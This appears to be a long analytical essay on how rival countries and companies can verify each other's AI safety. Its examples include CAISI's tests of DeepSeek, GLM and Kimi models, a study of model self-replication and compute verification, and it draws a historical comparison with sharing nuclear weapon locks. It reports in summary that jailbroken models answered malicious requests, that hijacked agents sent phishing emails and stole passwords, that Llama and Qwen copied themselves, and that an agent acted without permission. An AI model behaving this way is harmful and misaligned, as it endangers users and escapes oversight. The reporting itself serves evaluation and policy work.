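The harshest of these concerned DeepSeek. CAISI compared three of its models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, summarises the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also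 tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read while working for someone else. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions, and in the simulation they sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

A Chinese model from another company did better the following summer. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers gave the model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on it. When the testers' software kept refining its attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. But it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. It also never refused when given ten tasks that involved building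 a working attack on a web browser's code, with no criminal purpose mentioned.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might put in front of the version it sells, but compared it with American models that had their companies' filters switched on. That is the right comparison for someone worried about what a criminal can download, but a poor guide to how carefully Z.ai runs its own service. CAISI warns that tests of that service might give different results.

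CAISI has measured ability more thoroughly than safeguards. Ability matters to outsiders because it limits how much harm a careless rival's model could do. To combine many benchmarks into one score, CAISI adapts a method that examiners use for comparing students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

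A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI fits θ and δ to all the recorded successes and failures, then converts the abilities to a scale on which an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time.

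In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skill of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and scored how far it got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The other test was an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. It finished the whole attack in one of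 ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying.

What the public learns from such tests also depends on what the tester cares about. When CAISI evaluated an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it reported scores on eight ability benchmarks and how often the model's answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points (about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English), but nothing about safeguards. CAISI's parent department also has an obvious interest in the results. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced the DeepSeek findings as proof that "American AI dominates". A Chinese reader has reason to want a second opinion, though none of this makes the numbers wrong. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the department's AI centre, apparently CAISI under a longer name, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House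 office.

Testers can learn more from an open-weight model than from a closed one. Anyone who downloads the weights can run as many tests as they like without the developer noticing. They can study the model's internal calculations, or retrain it to remove its refusals and measure what it can do without them. With a closed model, testers have to send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can watch the requests, block the account or change the model partway through the tests. CAISI measured the full hacking skill of the American models by using versions with some safeguards switched off, which a foreign government would be unlikely to get.

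This puts Chinese testers at a disadvantage, because the strongest American models are closed and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its services in China. Chinese researchers have tested American models anyway. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai asked two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to make working copies of themselves. Llama succeeded in half its trials and Qwen in nine out of ten. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published tests of Chinese and American models in seven areas of risk, including hacking and deception, and concluded that none had crossed its "red lines".

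Even a perfect test of a released model would reveal little about the company behind it. OpenAI's accident in July involved a research model that no customer could use, and it happened in a test that ran without the usual safeguards. Testing every OpenAI product that month would have revealed no sign of it. Good results can also mislead. A model may refuse dangerous requests because its developer took great care, or because the developer trained it on answers from another company's model that refuses such requests.

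### Auditors and the right to publish

An auditor inside a company can, in principle, examine unreleased models, internal messages, and whether staff ran the tests that the rules require, none of which a black-box tester can see. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators working alongside their employees. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter in reply, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that sets out conditions the companies would have to meet.

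One point of dispute was who controls what gets published. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies privately sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would expose trade secrets or carry them to a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

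The companies disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve new firms' reports until those firms understand how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators may tell readers when the cuts were large. Reuters' sources said both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic seemed to have shifted in its talks with some evaluators.

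The fear of leaks is reasonable, since an engineer who has spent three months inside Anthropic would know things that OpenAI would pay for. But secrets and evidence of risk are often the same information, as another of Reuters' sources pointed out. A description of how a company trains its model to resist jailbreaks would help a competitor, but readers also need it to judge whether the training works. When the company decides what to cut, readers can't tell whether a missing page contained something valuable or something embarrassing. OpenAI lets evaluators disclose large cuts, which helps a little.

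Barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once also has a drawback. Someone who has worked inside only one company can judge whether its staff follow their own rules, but has no basis for saying whether they are more or less careful than another company's staff, which is the comparison rivals most need.

They also need to trust the evaluator. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic is paying for the work. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some other evaluators for a different reason, their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI catastrophe. A Chinese company would probably distrust both kinds of evaluator, and an American company would probably distrust an auditor from Beijing.

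### People who leave

Employees know things about safety culture that no test can measure, such as whether managers listen when someone asks for more time. Two departures in the autumn of 2026 made some of this public.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reported the resignation in its newsletter, along with the view of Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads its research on making models behave as intended. In a personal estimate, not a company reply, Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. This suggests that the two researchers disagreed less about the size of the danger than about whether to keep working at Anthropic.

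David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to the news site Digital Market Reports. Robinson's criticism matters to outsiders deciding how far to trust those reports, since few people were better placed to compare them with what happened inside the company. But to act on it, a rival or regulator would need details, such as which tests the company cut short and who decided to do so.

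Testimony like this comes from people with a reason to speak. Contented employees rarely publish their reasons for staying, and the salaries and shares of those who stay depend on the company's reputation. The audience may also discount what it hears. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it.

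Companies also differ in how freely their staff can talk. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblower policies. Its reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee, and they cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. They found no reported cases at DeepSeek or Z.ai and disagreed about what that meant. Engineers there may have had little to complain about, or no safe way to complain. A company with many public critics could therefore be more careless than its rivals, or its staff could be freer to criticise it.

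### What outsiders know about Chinese practice

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and promotes AI safety, regularly surveys Chinese laws, technical standards, research papers and company statements in *State of AI Safety in China*. Most of these appear only in Chinese, so foreigners would otherwise miss them. In the 2025 edition, Concordia found that the number of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. This is good evidence that Chinese researchers take the subject seriously, but weaker evidence about developers, because universities and state laboratories write many of the papers and an engineer at a company may never read them.

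Outsiders have only limited information about the companies themselves. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the reviewers credited it with some meaningful preparation for incidents and for risks from its own staff's use of its models. Alibaba Cloud splits safety work between the team that builds its models and a separate security team. Neither company had published a full safety framework. The reviewers thought both companies' grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative.

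Moonshot did seem to show initiative in October 2026, when it announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing the weights. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks it used in later training, while keeping the model's general coding skills. This is a more sensible safeguard for an open-weight model than a filter, because people who download the model can leave out a filter but have to train the model themselves to restore a missing skill.

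China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) also reported the decision, but an outlet owned by the Chinese state has little reason to question it. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures when it made the announcement. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November, which would let outsiders test the model's remaining skill but not confirm what Moonshot removed. Moonshot also said that it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a narrow promise that leaves it free to release a model just behind the best. Still, Zhipu, under the same regulator, had made nearly the opposite choice that autumn when it released GLM-5.3 with strong hacking skills.

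The Chinese government was also showing more concern. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and limiting exports of tools that use AI to find security flaws. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Outsiders can learn from a *Qiushi* essay what officials may say, and perhaps what regulators will soon demand, but not whether an engineer at DeepSeek can delay a launch.

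### What technical verification could confirm

Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they would support the option of a pause in frontier development. The Future of Life Institute notes that they set strict conditions, requiring well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on identical terms that everyone could verify. Researchers have proposed several ways to verify a pause, and most start with computing power because it is physical and hard to hide.

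California's law on frontier AI applies to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would take about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 100 days at 40% of their rated speed. The chips would draw tens of megawatts of electricity. Satellites can photograph the building that houses them, customs records may show them arriving, and the local power company will certainly notice the demand for electricity.

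Counting a developer's chips doesn't reveal what they are being used for. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way for inspectors to check. Software built into each chip would occasionally store a short code computed from the model it was training, and the code would change if the model changed. The developer would keep records of each training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the stored codes and check that they matched a declared run. They could also repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the records were genuine.

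Random checks can be powerful. If a secret run uses a fraction f of all the chips, and inspectors check n of them, the chance that they find at least one chip from the secret run is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are in the secret run, checking a random 300 gives a 95% chance of catching it, however many chips there are in total. But this holds only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips to choose from. A country that hid a whole data centre or smuggled in unregistered chips would escape the sampling. Better training methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given ability every year, so a limit that works today will gradually let more dangerous models through.

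A scheme like Shavit's could confirm how many declared chips a rival has, roughly how large its training runs are, and whether it has stopped them. With more work, it might confirm that a particular safety test or monitoring program had run on a particular model. A firm willing to pause only if its rivals do would need to know most of this.

Safety culture isn't on the list, because much of it leaves no trace in a chip. A chip produces the same fingerprint on a quiet day as in the week before a launch, when culture matters. In July, inspectors at OpenAI would have found declared computers running a declared test, but they wouldn't have learned how staff had handled the warning from May. Similarly, an inspector could have confirmed that an American nuclear missile had a coded lock without learning that the code was reportedly all zeros. People also behave differently when they know that an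 inspector is coming.

### Whether one country's developers are the careless ones

The safety index is strong evidence that Chinese developers publish less about their safety work than American developers do, but weak evidence that they do less of it. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, and most of that gap comes from the domains that reward published documents and procedures. In risk assessment, the letter grades average about 1.8 for the American companies and zero for the Chinese ones. In current harms, which depends most on how released models behave, the averages are about 1.5 and 1.4, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both did better than Meta and xAI. The index therefore only weakly supports the assumption, held by many Americans who write about AI policy, that Chinese developers are the careless ones.

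CAISI's tests are better evidence for the common belief because they don't rely on companies' own claims. DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak, which was a bad failure, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both attempted attacks that a cautious developer would have trained them to refuse. Chinese companies also release their strongest known models as open weights, which lets anyone remove their safeguards. The leading American companies were ahead in 2026 on the narrower question of how well released models resist misuse. GLM-5.2's results suggest that the lead had shrunk since DeepSeek was tested, although the tests differed too much for a precise comparison.

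The best-documented break-ins of 2026 all involved American models, but this is weak evidence that American developers were more careless, because they also had the most capable models and published their own accidents. Alibaba Cloud had an incident in which an agent acted without permission, and the index's reviewers thought the company had dealt with it properly. Nobody outside China can say how many other incidents Chinese developers had.

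A developer's nationality also predicts its score on the index less well than the belief implies. Anthropic and xAI, both American, are 2.01 points apart, almost twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages. The panel ranked Z.ai, a Chinese developer, above xAI, so an American official who trusted every domestic developer over every Chinese one would have disagreed with its ranking.

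## How the United States shared nuclear weapon locks with its rivals

Between 1961 and 1963, American officials told the Soviet Union how they kept nuclear weapons locked. Three decades later the United States gave Russia more advanced help of the same kind, but it turned down China and Pakistan. The permissive action link, a coded lock for nuclear weapons, had become much more complicated by then, which partly explains the difference.

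### How a permissive action link works

The United States first wanted the lock because of its allies. Around 1960 it kept nuclear weapons at bases in several NATO countries, ready for allied forces to use in a war. American inspectors touring these bases found a plane on the runway with live nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. One of the visitors asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot decided to take off. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

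By June 1962 President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had outlined a crash programme to fit coded locks to the American weapons in Europe (Executive Office of the President, *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). According to the computer scientist Bellovin, in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), the main worry was that an ally, or a Soviet army overrunning West Germany, would physically capture a weapon, and rogue American launch crews were a much smaller concern.

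The early lock was a coded switch that designers at Los Alamos put in the bomb's arming circuit. A bomb needs a strong burst of electricity to set off its explosives, and it builds up the charge in capacitors shortly before use. The capacitors couldn't charge while the switch was open. A cable ran from the switch, deep inside the weapon, to a socket that the crew could reach. To close the switch, the crew plugged a portable box into the socket and entered the correct four-digit code.

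A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values. At ten seconds a try, a patient thief could get through all of them in about 28 hours. Later models therefore shut down after too many wrong codes. If a lock allows k tries at a code of d digits, the chance of guessing it is:

P = k / 10ᵈ

If a lock allowed five tries (an invented figure), a thief would have one chance in 200,000 of guessing a six-digit code and one in 200 billion of guessing the twelve-digit code used by the most advanced model. Newer locks also let pilots enter the code from the cockpit and let commanders unlock a whole group of weapons with one message. They had some codes that worked only for training and others that permanently disabled the weapon.

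A thief who can't guess the code may try to bypass the lock, as a car thief does by joining the ignition wires. The first locks were fairly easy to bypass this way, so designers put later ones deep inside the weapon. By 1964, engineers at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, had shown that they could make a weapon disable itself if anyone tampered with the lock. Some later weapons have a protective skin around the lock or the entire weapon, and piercing it ruins the weapon.

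PALs protect against people, while other devices protect against accidents such as fires and plane crashes. An environmental sensing device, for example, keeps a missile's warhead unarmed until its sensors register the acceleration and free fall of a real flight. Many American warheads also have two "strong links", barriers that let the arming power through only after the right signal. Engineers estimate that an accident would defeat one of them less than once in a thousand times. The chance of defeating both is then less than:

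1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

This holds only if the two barriers fail independently, and showing that they do takes detailed analysis of the particular warhead. An American could describe the 1962 switch to a foreign engineer without revealing much about the bomb around it. It is much harder to describe a protective skin or a pair of strong links without doing so, because they have to fit the weapon.

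### What American officials told the Soviet Union

In 1961 the Pentagon helped a magazine publish an article about American safeguards on nuclear weapons. Soviet officials read the American press closely, so the article could reach them without anyone having to negotiate or hand over a document.

John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, went further in December 1962, about two months after the Cuban missile crisis. In a speech at an arms-control conference at the University of Michigan, he publicly described permissive action links, which the United States had just begun fitting to its weapons in Europe. In 1963 Americans discussed the subject with Soviet participants at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of informal meetings between scientists from both blocs, and again at a meeting in Chicago.

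These disclosures revealed that a small coded switch in the arming circuit can keep a weapon useless to anyone without the code, and that the Americans considered it reliable enough to install. The Americans shared very little engineering detail, but a country that had built its own hydrogen bomb could work out the rest. They gave up almost nothing by sharing the idea. Knowing that American bombs had locks didn't help the Soviet Union build a better bomb, and it made stealing an American one less attractive.

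The disclosure probably also had a more immediate use, even if no Soviet engineer ever copied the locks. Bellovin notes that, less than 20 years after the end of the Second World War, Moscow was very worried about West Germany getting nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders could learn from a public speech about the locks that German pilots whose planes carried American bombs couldn't use the bombs without an American code.

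### Whether the Soviets used what they heard

Some evidence suggests that the Soviet Union adopted locks, but witnesses disagree. Anatoly Gribkov, a Soviet general who helped plan the missile deployment to Cuba, implied in a book he wrote with an American general that Soviet weapons had technical controls at some point. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote in his memoirs that the Soviets weren't interested when Americans approached them about PALs in 1971. According to Reed, they never had such locks and relied on layers of people watching one another.

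In 1994, Washington and Moscow agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other. *Defense*, a column in Reason magazine about the agreement, complained that nobody could verify Russia's longstanding claim to have the same firing procedures as the United States. A Russian officer who described his country's locks to an American also had an obvious reason to sound reassuring.

Even clear proof that the Soviets had locks wouldn't show where they got the idea. During the Cuban crisis, Fidel Castro urged Nikita Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if American troops invaded the island. After the crisis, Soviet leaders were more determined to keep nuclear operations, including those of their Warsaw Pact allies, under strict central command. McNaughton gave his speech within weeks of the crisis. If Soviet engineers began work on locks in 1963, they could have been responding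 to McNaughton or to Castro, and the timing wouldn't show which. Settling the question would take something like a Soviet design memo citing the American device.

Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command, thought the Soviet Union already had strict central control of its nuclear weapons. In his 1993 book *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, he judged Soviet safeguards stricter than those of any other nuclear power, including the United States. One American president after another, meanwhile, had given senior commanders conditional authority to launch, according to declassified documents that Blair (2014) describes in a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents. The presidents had a strong reason to delegate, because a small number of Soviet warheads could have killed America's leaders and destroyed the means of sending their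 orders.

If Blair was right, American officials were recommending locks to a country that already controlled its weapons more strictly than the United States did. That doesn't make the disclosure a mistake, since the United States gave up almost nothing by it and nobody in Washington in 1962 could have known how strict Soviet control was. But the episode is much better evidence that a country can be willing to tell a rival about a safety device than that the disclosure made the rival safer.

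### Ding's comparison of four cases

Agnew thought the country with the best safeguards should share them with everybody. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told the New York Times in 2007, naming India, Pakistan, China and Iran as examples. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) asks why the United States has so often withheld its safeguards.

The usual explanations for why a country might not share nuclear locks concern its motives. Helping may look like approval of nuclear weapons and tempt other states to build them. Politicians who help a rival may face a backlash at home. The political scientist Peter Feaver has also objected that locks encourage riskier deployment. Ding doesn't dismiss these motives, but he argues that the explanations leave out the technology itself and the process of handing it over, which can prevent a government from sharing a device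 even when it wants to.

Ding's explanation has two variables, the complexity of the technology and the strength of technical contact between the two countries' weapons scientists. Countries can share a simple device without much contact, but sharing a complex one requires it. He tests this on four cases, using archives and interviews with senior people.

| Case | Technology | Technical contact | What the United States did |
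|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic | Limited | Shared it |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Weak | Withheld it |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Weak | Withheld it |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Strong | Shared it |

Contact between engineers matters for complex devices because much of the know-how is tacit. A drawing of an American protective skin won't help a foreign laboratory much in building a lock that nobody can bypass, because the skin fits an American warhead. The laboratory's engineers need to know which of their own circuits to interrupt, how far a sensor can drift over twenty years before it disables a working weapon, and what a bad seal looks like. Experts normally teach these things by examining someone else's work and pointing out what is wrong with it. But the foreign engineers can't show anyone their warhead, and the Americans can't describe theirs.

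According to Ding, scientists get around this by working together long enough to trust each other, so that they can pass on tacit knowledge without divulging sensitive information. This takes time because both sides have to learn how to discuss a problem in general terms and which questions to avoid.

The recipient also has to trust the donor, because an enemy would like to control a device that can stop a weapon from working. Soviet engineers who heard about a coded switch could build their own and know everything in it. But a modern lock is a sealed box of electronics, and a country that accepts one from a rival, or builds one to a rival's design, can't easily rule out a hidden backdoor. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected American technology in their warheads might include a secret "kill switch".

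After September 2001, the United States paid for help to Pakistan, such as training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites, but it did not share the locks. Pakistan had tested its first nuclear weapons only in 1998, and its weapons scientists had almost no working relationship with American ones.

Russian scientists did have such a relationship, as American and Russian weapons laboratories had worked together since 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. In December 1994 the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, under which their specialists shared technical information on protecting warheads from accidents and unauthorised use. This is the only one of Ding's four cases in which complex technology passed between former enemies.

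### China's requests and the Cox report

China asked for help with PALs in 1982, well before Ding's case begins. That year Agnew, by then a private citizen, became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur, and his hosts asked him to take the request back to Washington. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty didn't allow such help. Agnew considered the refusal very short-sighted.

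The legal reason looks weak. The treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping non-nuclear countries acquire nuclear weapons, but a lock isn't a weapon, and China counts as a nuclear power because it tested its first weapon in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff.

Siegfried Hecker ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and led its contacts with China's weapons scientists. In 1994 he and his colleagues described the state of Chinese warheads in a paper for the Department of Energy. The Chinese had apparently built their weapons to be reliable, and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads didn't seem to be "one-point safe", so if the conventional explosive went off by accident at a single point, it might have caused a significant nuclear explosion. They also seemed to lack the kind of explosive that is less likely to go off in a fire or a fall. If this was accurate, an accident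 at a Chinese base could have been far worse than a similar accident at an American one.

Hecker wanted the laboratories to work together on several subjects, including weapon safety, in which the Chinese had expressed particular interest. The State Department narrowed the programme to non-proliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear materials. A group of officials from six agencies oversaw the contacts, and much of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage. Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons designers because mostly other people worked on the permitted subjects. A Chinese official later told Hecker that only about 100 of the weapons academy's 20,000 employees worked on those subjects. The Americans hoped that a few years of success on less sensitive subjects would build enough trust for the two sides to work together on warhead safety.

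In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. That October the committee widened its inquiry to espionage at the weapons laboratories. A Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China had detailed information on American warheads, including the W-88, which submarines carry. The Cox report, finished in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. In March the New York Times ran a front-page story about a breach at Los Alamos, and the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-American scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

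The exchange between the weapons laboratories stopped. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact, and China broke off relations with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah had reviewed the damage for the CIA and concluded that China had obtained secrets by spying and that these had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American warheads. It also advised the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts for safety and for command and control before giving them up. A group of scholars at Stanford University found factual errors in the Cox report and called some of its conclusions unwarranted.

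Hecker is hardly neutral about the Cox report, which accused the laboratory he had just finished running. But he also reports the Jeremiah panel's finding that espionage took place, and his account of what followed is hard to attribute to bias. In 2003 the head of America's nuclear weapons agency wrote to China offering to resume the work. The Chinese general in charge wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. The Bush administration was willing to call it legal but not mutually beneficial, because the Cox report had persuaded too many people that only China had gained. The laboratories never resumed the programme.

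China improved its warheads anyway. In 1994 its scientists told Hecker that they needed a few more nuclear tests before a test ban to make what they described as safety improvements. In July 1996 China claimed to have demonstrated a device with the less sensitive explosives. The same series of tests also helped it design smaller, lighter warheads. American help with safety might not have changed China's plans, but it would have weakened one argument for testing.

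### How well the theory holds up

Four cases are weak evidence for the theory. The United States did the sharing in all of them, so the results may depend on its particular laws, laboratories and Congress. The only simple technology is also the only one from the 1960s, so anything else that changed in the following thirty years could explain the difference. The cases also don't include a simple device that the United States withheld, or a complex one that it shared without much contact, either of which would count against the theory.

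The case of Pakistan gives little reason to prefer one explanation over another, because the United States would very likely have refused to share its locks even if the two countries' scientists had been old friends. Pakistan had tested weapons in defiance of American pressure and had never joined the Nonproliferation Treaty. It didn't count as a nuclear power under that treaty, so the legal objection was stronger than for China.

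The comparison between Russia and China is the most informative because both cases involved complex technology in the same decade and some of the same American scientists. But Washington also had political reasons to treat the two countries differently. American officials feared that the collapse of the Soviet Union would leave thousands of warheads poorly guarded, while Hecker expected similar turmoil in China and didn't find it. The Americans also had less to give away in Russia. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests to China's 45, so the Russians worked with the Americans as peers, while China had more to learn. A government worried only about leaking weapons secrets would have made the same two choices.

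Politics helps determine how much contact rival laboratories have, which is a deeper problem for the theory. China's weapons scientists were eager to work with Los Alamos in 1994. Contact stayed weak largely because American officials restricted it, and it later ended because of a congressional report. The theory may be right that the laboratories couldn't have shared complex devices without more trust, but they had no chance to build that trust because of politics.

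Ding's account of the mechanism is more convincing than his comparison of cases. The principle of the coded lock had been public for almost twenty years when the Chinese asked Agnew for help, so they presumably knew it already and wanted something that a speech couldn't give them. Hecker's 1994 paper also suggested that Russia might by then have helped China with PALs. Russian and Chinese weapons institutes had begun working together in 1992, and a Russian team had travelled to the main Chinese weapons centre the following year to run experiments. This is only a suspicion so far, but if Russia did provide the locks, it would be a case of a different country sharing complex technology after close contact, as the theory predicts.

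### The dispute over the Minuteman codes

The four cases are only about whether a country gets a lock. A country that has locks may still not use them properly, and the United States may have failed to do so with its own missiles.

In the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off deciding whether to fit coded locks to the Minuteman, America's new land-based missile, until they had a feasibility report. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, believed for the rest of his time in office and long afterwards that he had personally made sure the missiles got them. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) describes telling him that the locks were installed, but that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had quietly set the code to eight zeros, and that every crew knew it. McNamara replied that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked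 and outraged".

Blair knew the panel from his service as an Air Force officer from 1972 to 1974. The National Park Service records that he worked 24-hour shifts in an underground bunker, where he was responsible for ten Minuteman missiles and served as a backup for 40 more. He wrote that crews following the launch checklist had to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled in anything but zeros. He said this was because Strategic Air Command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock getting in the way of an authorised one. If Soviet warheads had destroyed Washington before anyone could send the code, a working lock would have prevented crews from launching the missiles.

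The House Armed Services Committee later asked the military whether this was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military flatly denied anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

Blair (2015) responded with the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition has a picture of the panel with all eight dials at zero, and instructs crews to keep them there "under normal conditions". That instruction alone doesn't prove his claim, because zeros could have been a resting position, and crews could have received the real code in a war. The 1978 manual does give a resting position that was not the code, a row of alternating Ps and 7s. The launch checklists are better evidence. In 1973 the crew only had to turn a switch, but the 1978 checklist also had a step for entering a code.

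Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 also suggests that the code was kept in the launch control centre (LCC), where the crew sat. It describes replacing the panels and "removing the launch enable code from the LCC", which the Air Force could hardly have done unless the code had been there before. The denial that Congress received concerned the digits, but whether or not they were all zeros, the crews very probably had everything they needed to unlock the missiles.

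Bellovin objects instead that the Minuteman panel wasn't strictly a PAL. A PAL sits inside the weapon and keeps the bomb from detonating, while this system controlled the missile that carried it. Blair's story therefore doesn't show that anyone defeated the locks McNaughton had described in 1962. The distinction would have mattered little to people in a Soviet city, whose safety depended on the missile not being launched.

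Blair gave two accounts of how the Air Force stopped using the all-zero code. In 2004 he described pressing the Air Force to activate the locks and publishing an article in 1977 about the danger of terrorists seizing a launch centre, and noted that the change came that year. In 2015 he quoted the official history, which attributes the change to a plan to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted to employ fewer crews, so the remaining officers would be on duty more often and would need to sleep during their shifts. A safety rule required two qualified people to watch each other whenever they were near the controls. To let one of them sleep, the Air Force had to make sure that the other couldn't launch the missiles alone, so it took the code out of the bunker.

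If Blair is right, the Air Force installed a lock and then defeated it for years through its own practice, and the defence secretary who had ordered the lock did not know. During that time, the main protection against an unauthorised launch was the rule that two people watch each other. Blair says crews were breaking that rule throughout by falling asleep.

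## Which AI safety practices can be passed to a rival

The coded lock was easy to share because the idea could be explained in a speech and didn't help anyone build a better bomb. Some AI safety practices are nearly as simple. Others depend on know-how that a developer's new employees take months to learn, and a few would make a rival's models more powerful as well as safer.

### Which research rivals could do together

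In 2025 Ben Bucknall and co-authors examined which kinds of technical AI safety research rival states could do together at acceptable risk. Joint research might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It might expose other secrets, since studying how AI could attack a country's computer networks may require describing those networks. It might also let the rival do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The group assessed four areas of research against these risks.

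| Area | Could it make models more capable? | Could it expose secrets? | Could a rival abuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: confirming claims about an AI system | Rarely | Yes, inspectors may see chips and security measures | Yes, by building in a way to cheat |
| Protocols: written procedures and standards | Very unlikely | Hardly, if they record shared knowledge | Mainly by bending standards to favour its own companies |
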